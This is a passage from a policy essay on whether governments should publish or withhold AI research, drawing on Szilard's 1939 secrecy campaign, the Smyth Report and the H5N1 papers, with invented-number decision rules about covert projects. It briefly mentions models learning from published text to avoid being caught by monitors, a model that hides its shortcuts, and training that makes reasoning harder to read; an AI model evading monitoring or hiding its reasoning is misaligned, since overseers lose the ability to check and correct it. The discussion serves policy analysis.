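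More basically, verification requires someone to first write the rule as a precise test. "This run used fewer than 10^27 operations" is easy to test. "No reward depended on the written reasoning" is harder, because a reward for the final answer can also shape the reasoning that leads to it. "The company did nothing dangerous" is too vague to test. Good verification could therefore largely replace publication in enforcing a clear rule, but it can do little to help anyone decide what the rule should be, because it is designed to hide anything outsiders didn't ask about. The filtered transparency in the AI Futures Project's plan would help more with that decision, because its auditors could look for things they hadn't known to ask about.

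### When is secrecy a real protection?

Companies sometimes withhold details of their safeguards because attackers could exploit them. Security engineers call this "security by obscurity" and tend to distrust it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned everything about the system except the key. By that standard, a filter that fails as soon as people know how it works is a bad filter. Even without knowing the design, attackers can send the filter thousands of requests until they find a weakness. Secrecy also hides the design from researchers who might have reported that weakness.

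The argument is strong when a company wants to hide the general design of its monitoring or a bad test result. It is weaker for a specific vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet, such as those METR found at Anthropic. A published description could also teach models how to avoid being caught, because they learn from text on the internet.

Software companies have a reasonable compromise for such cases. Someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days, by which time the developer should have fixed it. The disclosure laws have no equivalent. A company in California has to keep the unredacted text for five years but never has to publish it, even if the reason for the redaction disappeared after a month.

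Kerckhoffs's argument that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret hardly applies to algorithms. A company that hides its training method is protecting the method itself, which a covert project could use after reading about it. The case for secrecy is therefore often weak for information about safety, but much stronger for a technique that saves compute.

### What a regulator can demand

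Disclosure laws list in advance what a company must hand over, while an investigator can ask for whatever seems relevant to a suspected offence. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

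The FTC used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need a new AI law for this inquiry. It can use that power to obtain internal messages and drafts, which no company would put in a transparency report, and to question the people who wrote them. A government might learn this way that a company had told customers it could monitor its model's reasoning when its engineers knew it could not. The inquiry could presumably also cover a training method if the method was relevant to whether such a claim was true.

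An FTC investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong, and investigators look for broken promises. A company that promised nothing about keeping its models' reasoning readable would be hard to accuse of deception. Anthropic has said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed, so the FTC might influence technical decisions through a law written for misleading advertisements and unfair business practices.

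The public also learns little while an investigation is under way. US law generally keeps the documents confidential, and much of what the FTC finds may never become public unless it brings a case. This confidentiality protects algorithms from covert projects, but it would also make any political misuse of such demands harder to spot.

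## What happened when nuclear physics and virology faced the same choice?

Physicists in 1939 and virologists in 2011 also had to decide whether to publish research that others could turn into weapons. The physicists' case is closer to AI because it involved hostile states, secret projects and a scarce material. The virologists' case shows how hard it is to redact research that already exists.

### Szilard's campaign to withhold results

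Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If a nucleus split by one neutron released several more, those neutrons could split other nuclei, perhaps explosively. When news of uranium fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he asked colleagues to keep the next experiments secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the idea down, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that it would work.

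By mid-March, teams in New York and Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. Hitler had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a plan to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team. Physicists would send their papers to journals to record who was first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised to cooperate.

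Joliot refused because he believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. They did not expect manuscripts circulating in four countries to stay out of German and Soviet hands. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The paper soon led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

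Szilard had more success in 1940, when Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the historian Mark Walker has found that another German physicist identified the impurities that had spoiled the measurement, and that army officials thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. The secrecy also misled allies in Britain, where reactor scientists considered carbon unpromising too.

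In June 1940 an American journal still printed a paper on neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, because its authors hadn't seen the connection with fission. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send every paper on fission to his committee. He told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without a government order.

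Secrecy came too late to stop at least one important paper. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had already published a calculation of critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that the paper helped both British and Soviet physicists. Peierls and a colleague used it to work out that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium instead of tons, which led Britain to start its project. Two Soviet physicists used the same paper to reach an estimate of 10 kilograms in 1941. The key idea could be copied from a journal because it was short, as many algorithms are.

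### What the silence gave away

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a young Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too.

The letter may not have mattered much. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says the letter would probably not have been enough by itself, because Soviet intelligence had by then obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942.

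Flyorov's reasoning was sound all the same, and a rival could apply it to AI. If a laboratory that regularly publishes on a subject suddenly stops, others learn that the subject has become important, though not what the laboratory has found. Companies that publish almost nothing reveal little this way. Fist and colleagues propose publishing everything except a few breakthroughs, which would make gaps in the record much easier to notice.

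### What spies and uranium were worth

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design. The army's security staff at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that they caught no spies there.

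Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets are informed guesses. Holloway's book puts it at two to three years, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1994) mentions estimates of about two. The historian Michael Gordin suggests that espionage may have saved the Soviets little time, because they checked everything they received, but that it made them surer of success. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected that the early reports were a trap.

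A shortage of uranium held back the Soviet project. In August 1945, Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough of it. A search party then found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, believed that this saved a year in building the first reactor. The find may therefore have saved a third to a half as much time as all the spies did. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them in uranium mining or prospecting.

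The Americans had tried to exploit this weakness. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that his country controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. But the Soviets soon found large deposits in East Germany, so American control of the material probably only delayed their bomb.

Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb did not hold the Soviets back for long either. Fuchs told them about early American ideas, but Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that these did not lead to a workable design. News of American progress made Soviet physicists hurry, and they found their own equivalent of the successful American design and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test.

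### The Smyth Report

Within days of bombing Nagasaki, the United States published an official account of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. The report is probably the closest precedent for publishing AI research, because a government deliberately told its citizens, and therefore its rivals, how a dangerous new technology worked.

In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth explained that people had wanted the report for opposite reasons. Some thought citizens needed the facts to judge what atomic weapons meant for politics. Those in charge of secrecy expected leaks from the many thousands of people involved, and wanted an official text to set the limit on what anyone could say. The authorities drew up criteria for what to include, and a reviewer checked the draft paragraph by paragraph.

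The Smyth Report described the main ways to produce bomb material and the physics behind them. It left out how to make the porous barriers that separate uranium isotopes and did not mention implosion, the technique that sets off a plutonium bomb. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, the report's emphasis on physics was misleading because much of the difficulty lay in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

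One deletion may have drawn attention to the information it removed. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working, without explaining the cause. The next edition omitted this sentence. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the later edition but restored it, so they had evidently compared the two.

Soviet engineers certainly used the Smyth Report. Gordin describes it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems and a textbook for the thousands of people who joined the project. The textbook mattered even though the Soviets had spies, because Kurchatov shared the stolen documents with only a few people but could give the Smyth Report to anyone. Many of his scientists thought that his hints came from another Soviet team. A covert AI project might also have to hide stolen algorithms from most of its staff,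 so publication could help it even if its leaders already knew the methods.

Smyth thought the harm was small because other countries already knew the basic principles and Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible. They still needed an enormous industrial effort, but he did not think it mattered much whether secrecy could have delayed them by months or even a year or two. Learning about the spies removed his last doubts about having published. He was hardly a neutral judge, and a delay of a year or two looked less important in 1962 than it might have in 1950, when Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South. Some historians think he agreed partly because he now had the bomb. Nobody has managed to separate the report's effect from that of the spies.

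The report's benefit is easier to see. In late 1945 Congress was considering a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Many scientists campaigned against the bill, and Congress set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. Smyth found it hard to imagine that debate if the public had known less. The report seems to have improved regulation, although the scientists who led the campaign had worked on the bomb and would have understood it without the report.

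### Secrecy by law

This open debate produced a law that imposed extreme secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classed all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power as "restricted data", unless the Commission released it. The category included even ideas that a private citizen worked out alone, so lawyers later described such information as "born secret". Anyone who passed it on to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, lost most of its access to this information.

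Secrecy soon affected public debate. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later, and the public could not read their report for more than twenty years. In 1950 the Commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Outsiders had no chance to test the arguments on either side, though greater openness might not have changed Truman's decision.

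Congress kept some oversight through a joint committee whose members could see secret information. This resembled filtered transparency, with a few informed people acting on behalf of everyone else. But the Commission both promoted atomic energy and regulated its safety, and it sometimes used secrecy to protect itself. In a 1947 memo, the Commission told staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In some of these experiments, researchers had injected hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent. The public learned the full story only in the 1990s, after a presidential committee investigated.

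Officials inside a secret organisation may also prefer not to know what their staff are doing. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, model a manager who can monitor a researcher perfectly and at no cost, but would then share the blame for anything controversial. The manager may therefore choose not to look, and still benefit if the work succeeds. They illustrate this with two CIA projects, the early spy satellites and a notorious attempt at mind control. A government that relied on auditors inside a sealed AI laboratory might have a similar reason not to ask them too many questions.

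### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. Health authorities could use the two papers, submitted to *Science* and *Nature*, to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses, but someone could also use them to learn how to make a pandemic virus.

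In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government was to find a way to send the full versions to scientists who needed them. The journals were willing to consider this, but nobody could set up such a system quickly. It would have had to determine which scientists in which countries qualified, then stop hundreds of them from passing the details on. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this harder. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

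The board changed its mind at the end of March, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits for surveillance. The revisions made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board, had also helped fund both studies. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

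The policies that followed focused on the stages of research before publication. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. From 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, then began reviewing projects individually. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written stricter rules.

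There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the two papers, but we can infer little about the risk from this, since a single misuse could be catastrophic. The episode is better evidence about redaction. The board took weeks to choose what to cut, while getting the missing parts to the right people proved impractical. The AI Futures Project's filtered transparency would avoid some of this difficulty because its auditors would already be on site.

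### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare such cases. They ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge without publication, and whether each could apply it. For defenders, they also ask how many people would look for a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Publication helps attackers most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it.

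Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone, whereas publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps attackers without helping anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place AI closer to the centrifuge than most AI researchers did at the time. They mention criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which exploits people's trust in familiar voices, a weakness no patch can fix.

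The table gives rough answers to their questions for the cases above and for the training method that saves compute but hides some of a model's reasoning.

| Published knowledge | Would an adversary get it anyway? | What else would it need? | Does it help defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron measurements, 1939 | Yes, probably within months | A huge industrial effort | It alerted Britain as well as Germany |
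| Smyth Report, 1945 | Mostly, through spies | Uranium, reactors and factories | Not against a bomb, but it helped citizens to judge policy |
| H5N1 papers, 2012 | A few skilled teams might | A good laboratory | Somewhat, through surveillance and vaccines |
| The AI training method | Often, after a delay | Chips and engineers | Yes, by exposing the drawback |

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject an argument that influenced Joliot, that holding back is pointless because someone else will soon publish. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is reasonable advice for a community or a government setting a rule, but it doesn't solve the problem of a single laboratory that holds back while others publish.

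They considered only deliberate misuse, and left out rivalry between states and the value of openness for holding laboratories to account. In an appendix, they note that accidents are different because the main remedy is to fix the technology itself. This difference matters a great deal for AI, because a laboratory that adopts the training method may honestly fail to see what it has lost, whereas nobody needed outside experts to discover that an atomic bomb was dangerous. The nuclear comparison therefore probably understates how much publication could help AI safety.

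### How AI differs

The government knew the nuclear secrets that were kept from the public. With AI, private companies hold most of the knowledge, and even the government may not have it. The 1946 law also made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of the country's bomb material, while companies own most AI chips. Secrecy therefore leaves AI regulators worse informed than the Commission was.

The incentives have also changed. Szilard had to persuade academics to keep quiet even though they wanted credit for their work, and Breit could offer them that credit later. AI companies already keep quiet for profit, so a government that wanted openness would have to make them publish. A company that published alone would lose out to its rivals, much as a physicist who stayed silent alone in 1939 would have. If a government instead wanted to stop publication, it could not rely on a few journal editors,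 because AI researchers can put their papers online themselves.

An AI method is also quicker to use than a bomb design. Even after Stalin had made the bomb the top priority, the Soviet Union needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to build one from the information it had. A covert project that already has chips and engineers might adopt a new training method within weeks. In this respect AI is more like virology, where a skilled team with an existing laboratory could begin at once.

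Chips resemble uranium in that inspectors can count them. Chip production is easier to control than uranium production, since uranium lies in the ground in many countries, as Groves found out. But chips also have many harmless uses.

The largest difference from AI is that the amount of material needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. Better designs reduce it somewhat, but international inspectors still use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as their benchmark. The compute needed for a given AI capability has fallen by roughly a factor of three every year. At that rate, 25 kilograms would fall to about 100 grams in five years. A treaty limiting undeclared chips would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. Inspectors could learn from published research how fast to lower it, but a covert project could also learn how to do more with the chips it had.

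## How should the two risks be weighed?

A government choosing between publication and secrecy has to compare two changes. Publication should make a serious failure of regulation less likely, but it makes a covert project more likely to succeed. The government should publish more if

fall in the chance of regulatory failure × harm of that failure > rise in the chance of covert success × harm of that success

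As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a covert project exists, and publication raises its chance of success from 10 to 25 per cent. Publication then raises the overall chance of a successful covert project from 2 per cent (0.20 × 0.10) to 5 per cent (0.20 × 0.25). If a successful covert project and regulatory failure would do equal harm, publication is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of regulatory failure by more than 3 percentage points.

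Publication makes covert projects more likely, so outside critics must prevent enough regulatory failures to offset that risk. If regulation would fail 30 per cent of the time under secrecy, they need to prevent one failure in ten. If it would fail 6 per cent of the time, they need to prevent half. Below 3 per cent, even preventing every failure wouldn't offset the added risk.

The next table changes only the chance that a covert project exists.

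| Chance that a covert project exists | Publication must cut regulatory failure by more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 points |
| 20% | 3 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 12 points |

The rule shows what people are arguing about, but it can't settle the argument by itself, because reasonable people could defend any of the first three rows.

Publication could also change whether anyone starts a covert project. If cheaper methods led more states to try, and the chance that a project exists rose from 20 to 30 per cent, publication would raise the chance of covert success by 5.5 percentage points instead of 3 (0.30 × 0.25 − 0.20 × 0.10). But a state that can read everyone's research has less reason to fear falling behind, so publication could instead make covert projects less likely. If the chance that one exists fell below 8 per cent, covert success would be less likely than under secrecy,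 and publication would reduce both risks.

One of Plan A's authors has published a guess that a covert project under the plan would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. If that is right, publishing AI research can add at most 10 percentage points to the danger, and less in practice because many algorithms would leak anyway.

### What each camp has to believe

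The AI Futures Project considers poor regulation the greater danger. That view is right only if officials make serious mistakes without outside critics and fewer with them. The second condition is more doubtful, because in several of the disasters the group imagines, the monitoring works and the people in charge explain the warning away. Publication would do little about a regulator who has the facts and ignores them, except give courts and voters a better chance of noticing the failure.

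A further objection is that only one side might really publish. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China is good at financing and building infrastructure but poorly suited to radical transparency, independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to its military. He thinks Plan A assigns each country the tasks that suit the other. The plan partly addresses this, because monitoring devices from both countries would record the work in Chinese data centres. But the devices can't make it safe for a Chinese researcher to criticise a decision by Chinese officials, and publication is mainly meant to allow such criticism.

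Advocates of strict security worry more about what a rival state would gain from disclosure. In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner estimated that American algorithmic secrets, if companies could keep them, might be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He also argued that a longer lead would give the United States more time to work on safety.

The best reply is that a lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. When the research is secret, outsiders can't see whether the leader is doing so, and domestic competitors may be pushing it to hurry. The argument for secrecy also holds only if companies can keep their secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which calls for much tighter security, says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. If so, American regulators and academics would learn the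 most from publication, at least until security improves.

MIRI and others who want a halt would restrict knowledge. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty describes a ban on any training run above 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what was used to train GPT-4. The treaty would also forbid signatories from conducting, assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, which could include methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced AI. An international technical body could test new models, but the details of the results would be secret by default.

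*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, full version) calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but gives three reasons for doing it anyway. First, algorithms steadily improve. The treaty would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored site, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, that limit would have to fall to about 0.2 of an H100, roughly one home computer, within four years. Second, progress sometimes jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress. Third, a quite different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

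MIRI's position rests on the belief that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would most likely be a catastrophe. If that is true, publishing research only makes the people who build it better informed, and what they build is just as lethal. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working with AI systems on alignment to converge on wrong answers. Yet Soares doesn't think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop. Leaders would have to see that evidence and believe it, so even someone who wants to ban capabilities research has a reason to want findings about danger published.

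A halt does not remove the problem of poor regulation either. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would together decide which research to ban, with limited public scrutiny. They could easily ban work that would have helped people monitor AI systems. Enforcement would also be intrusive. *Article IX* would require each country to penalise banned research, and it suggests that inspectors interview people who used to do it and track their jobs and whereabouts.

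MIRI concedes in its paper that governments could abuse such powers. It argues that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance comes first and the benefit may never arrive.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects Plan A entirely. The AI Futures Project answered his nine published objections in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He thinks the worst abuses of the past came mostly from states, not from commerce, and that the plan's verification system would catch states that break the deal but not officials who abuse it. He also argues that compulsory publication would weaken property rights and discourage companies from inventing anything. He prefers trial and error, with precautions for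 a few specific risks such as biosecurity, although he agrees that governments could ask laboratories to be far more transparent in ordinary ways. His employer would have to give up its secrets under the plan, a fact he jokes about himself.

The AI Futures Project replied that the American government already has great power over AI companies. It can commandeer their production under the Defense Production Act or block a model's release with export controls, and the public can't see its reasons. Publication would let everyone else see more of what the government can already see. One reader of the exchange found this unconvincing, because a president who invokes those powers today uses up political capital and may lose in court, and a permanent monitoring system would make them easier to use. The reader has a point, but the objection applies to the whole deal more than to publication, because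 filtered transparency would need much the same monitoring and would let fewer people watch the monitors.

The same distinction applies to privacy. A critic of the AI Futures Project noted that Plan A would eventually allow about 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve customers with a firm guarantee that no records are kept, compared with 100 billion without one, a ratio of one to a million. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Whatever the share, these records concern what customers do with AI, and a government could keep them private while publishing all the research.

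Many of the sceptics' objections stem from doubt about how powerful AI will become. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who thinks Plan A would lead to authoritarian rule, told its defenders that evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control would change his mind. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he would side with the critics if AI were going to remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if superintelligence were due in 2030, but he doesn't know which is true. He suggests that the two camps should agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have ignored earlier red lines.

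Disagreement about how capable AI will become matters less to the case for publication than to the case for a halt. A halt would sacrifice an enormous amount if superintelligence never comes. Publishing safety tests or incident reports loses little whether or not it comes, so someone as unsure as Buterin could support it now.

### Would states cheat?

The example assumed a 20 per cent chance that a covert project exists. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the chance would be much lower. In a world frightened enough to adopt Plan A or dismantle the chip industry, the commenter argues, the American and Chinese governments would probably both be too afraid of AI to want a secret project. The commenter cannot think of anyone else who could hide 100,000 chips. The commenter also thinks that if governments had already destroyed their own chipmaking machines, spies would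 have a better than 70 per cent chance of finding a covert project, and somebody would very likely bomb it.

Another participant disagreed on game theory grounds, arguing that each state can always gain power over the other by going a little further than is good for both. If the states are very afraid, the participant said, they will agree on a lower limit and then cheat on it.

An example with invented units illustrates the reply. Suppose one step beyond the agreed limit gives the cheat 10 units of power, takes 10 from its rival, and creates a risk of disaster that each counts as a loss of 4. Together they lose 8, so they are right to forbid the step, but the cheat gains 6 (10 − 4). Now suppose both become more afraid, and each counts the risk as a loss of 12. Neither would take that step, because it would lose 2. But they would have set the limit lower in the first place, and each might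 again count the risk from the first step beyond that lower limit as a loss of only 4.

So fear mostly determines where the limit is set, and something else has to make states respect it. In the example, if a cheat who is caught loses 20 units, a 30 per cent chance of discovery cancels the gain of 6, and a 70 per cent chance turns it into an expected loss of 8. The commenter's argument about spies and bombs is therefore stronger than the one about fear. Publication weakens it somewhat, because a project with better algorithms needs fewer chips or less time and is harder to catch.

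The reply assumes that danger rises smoothly, so there is always a fairly safe step just past the line. If both governments believed that the next step might kill everyone, and put the line just before it, fear would be enough to stop them from crossing it. The commenter also answered that countries sometimes honour commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Soviet leaders did this even though they surely knew that a plague can spread back to the country that releases it. But the convention had no inspectors, while every version of an AI deal under discussion has many, so the case is stronger evidence that states may want to cheat than that they could do so undetected.

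Suspicion of covert projects can do damage even if nobody cheats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that governments probably had no large secret AI facilities in 2025, but may build them as they come to understand the stakes. It also says that leaders will have to weigh the risk that somebody is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A leader who thinks the other side has a hidden project may decide to break the agreement first. Any estimate of the harm from covert projects should therefore include the harm from false alarms, which good inspections would reduce under any disclosure policy.

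### Sharing with only the other superpower

Some people want to avoid both extremes by letting the US and Chinese governments see each other's research while keeping it from everyone else. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that this would still make an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence available to the two parties best able to run it in secret.

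He asked how the deal was supposed to survive the discovery of such an algorithm, and considered two answers. The first was that both governments might be so convinced of the danger that each would refuse to run the algorithm, even though the other could be running it undetected. He thought this possible, but it would demand much more of them than the deal does before the discovery, when each side can still check on the other. The second was that the restrictions might only be meant to buy time for safety research and to stop lone individuals.

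The critic who had proposed the restrictions chose something close to the second answer. But the critic put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent even if only the two governments had the algorithm, and hoped mainly that a delay would allow time for something unforeseeable to prevent extinction.

The decision rule shows how much the restriction is worth. Suppose the American and Chinese governments account for three quarters of the danger from covert projects, and everyone else for one quarter. In the earlier example, publication raises the risk from covert projects by 3 points compared with keeping the algorithms from everybody. Sharing them between the two governments adds 2.25 of those points, so hiding them from the rest of the world avoids only 0.75, and loses all the outside critics. If terrorists or smaller states were the main worry, the proportions would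 be reversed and the restriction would look much better.

Publication doesn't solve Finnveden's problem, though, because the two governments would still know the algorithm, and so would everyone else. But it would let other countries, scientists and voters learn something that secrecy would hide from them, which is that a small number of hidden chips had become dangerous and the old inspections were no longer good enough. They could then demand tighter inspections or a smaller stock of chips.

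Of the arrangements that allow new research, only a sealed site tries to keep the algorithm from the two governments as well.

### What a government can take back

Waiting has an advantage, which can be large, because a government can release withheld research later but can't recall a published method. Suppose there is an even chance that covert projects are a serious threat (the 50 per cent row of the table, a loss of 7.5 points) or a minor one (the 5 per cent row, a loss of 0.75 points), and that better inspections will show which within two years. Suppose also that publishing now would cut regulatory failure by 5 points, with each point counting the same as a point in the table.

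- Publishing now gains 5 points and costs 4.125 on average, a net gain of 0.875.
- Waiting, and publishing only if the threat proves minor, gives a net gain of 1.625 if the delay wastes a fifth of the benefit: 0.5 × (4 − 0.75).

Waiting is better here, even though publishing now passes the test, unless the delay loses more than half of the benefit. That could well happen, because during those two years regulators might approve the most dangerous systems, or one company might get so far ahead that no later rule could restrain it. An early mistake about a model that has escaped control would also be as permanent as any leak.

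Secrecy is also harder to lift in practice than in theory, because the people who could lift it are often the ones whose mistakes it hides. For example, the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb stayed secret long after the Soviet Union had tested one. A law that ended secrecy on a fixed date, unless officials gave a public reason to extend it, would preserve more of the advantage of waiting.

The advantage a covert project gains from published research fades if a government stops releasing new methods, which it can do at any time. The project then falls steadily further behind the frontier, except for what it steals or discovers itself. The exception is a rare idea that makes a dangerous system possible with few chips, because the project would not need later improvements.

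The AI Futures Project applies the argument one step earlier, to the discovery of an algorithm. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* treats discovery as irreversible because nobody can wipe the algorithm "from everyone's memories", so the project wants fewer discoveries. This position is consistent, but it makes the case for publication depend on the regulators who are supposed to slow the research down.

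### When the answer changes

Without an international agreement, a rival state doesn't have to hide its project. In the example, the chance that somebody is ready to use the published algorithms then rises from 20 per cent to nearly 100, and the added risk from publishing rises from 3 points to 15. Each point may represent less harm, since an open rival is less alarming than a covert one. A country acting alone still has a much weaker case for publishing its best algorithms than two countries that publish together, but it can disclose risks, incidents and the pace of progress.

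In MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, the United States and China would first track their own chips and share limited information. They would then regularly tell each other about the capabilities and hardware of their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come later, and none of the earlier steps requires either side to reveal an algorithm.

An agreement brings a new risk that it may collapse, and everyone in the renewed race could then use whatever was published under it. A government should therefore publish more if it expects the agreement to last twenty years than if it expects it to last three.

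The ability to find hidden chips may matter more than anything in the disclosure policy. If a covert project needs ten years, raising the investigators' yearly chance of finding it from 10 to 20 per cent would cut the project's chance of going undetected from 35 per cent (0.9^10) to 11 per cent (0.8^10). The risk added by publication in the example would then fall from 3 points to about 1. This suggests that governments should build and test the inspections before they open up the research. That works only if the inspections are trustworthy, and a government eager to publish, or a company eager not to, would have reasons to misjudge them.

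The rule need not give one answer for all research. Officials can apply it to each finding, still with a 20 per cent chance that a covert project exists and with invented figures for the rest:

| Finding | Project's chance of success if published (10% if not) | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model hides its shortcuts | 10% | about 0 |
| A training method cuts compute by two-thirds but makes reasoning harder to read | 13% | 0.6 points |
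| A new approach makes a dangerous system possible with very few chips | 60% | 10 points |

The test result should almost always be public. The case for publishing the training method is less clear, but outsiders need to learn at least about its drawback. The new approach is a good candidate for secrecy, even in a country that publishes nearly everything else. The 10 points are probably too low, because many more groups could start a project if so few chips were enough.

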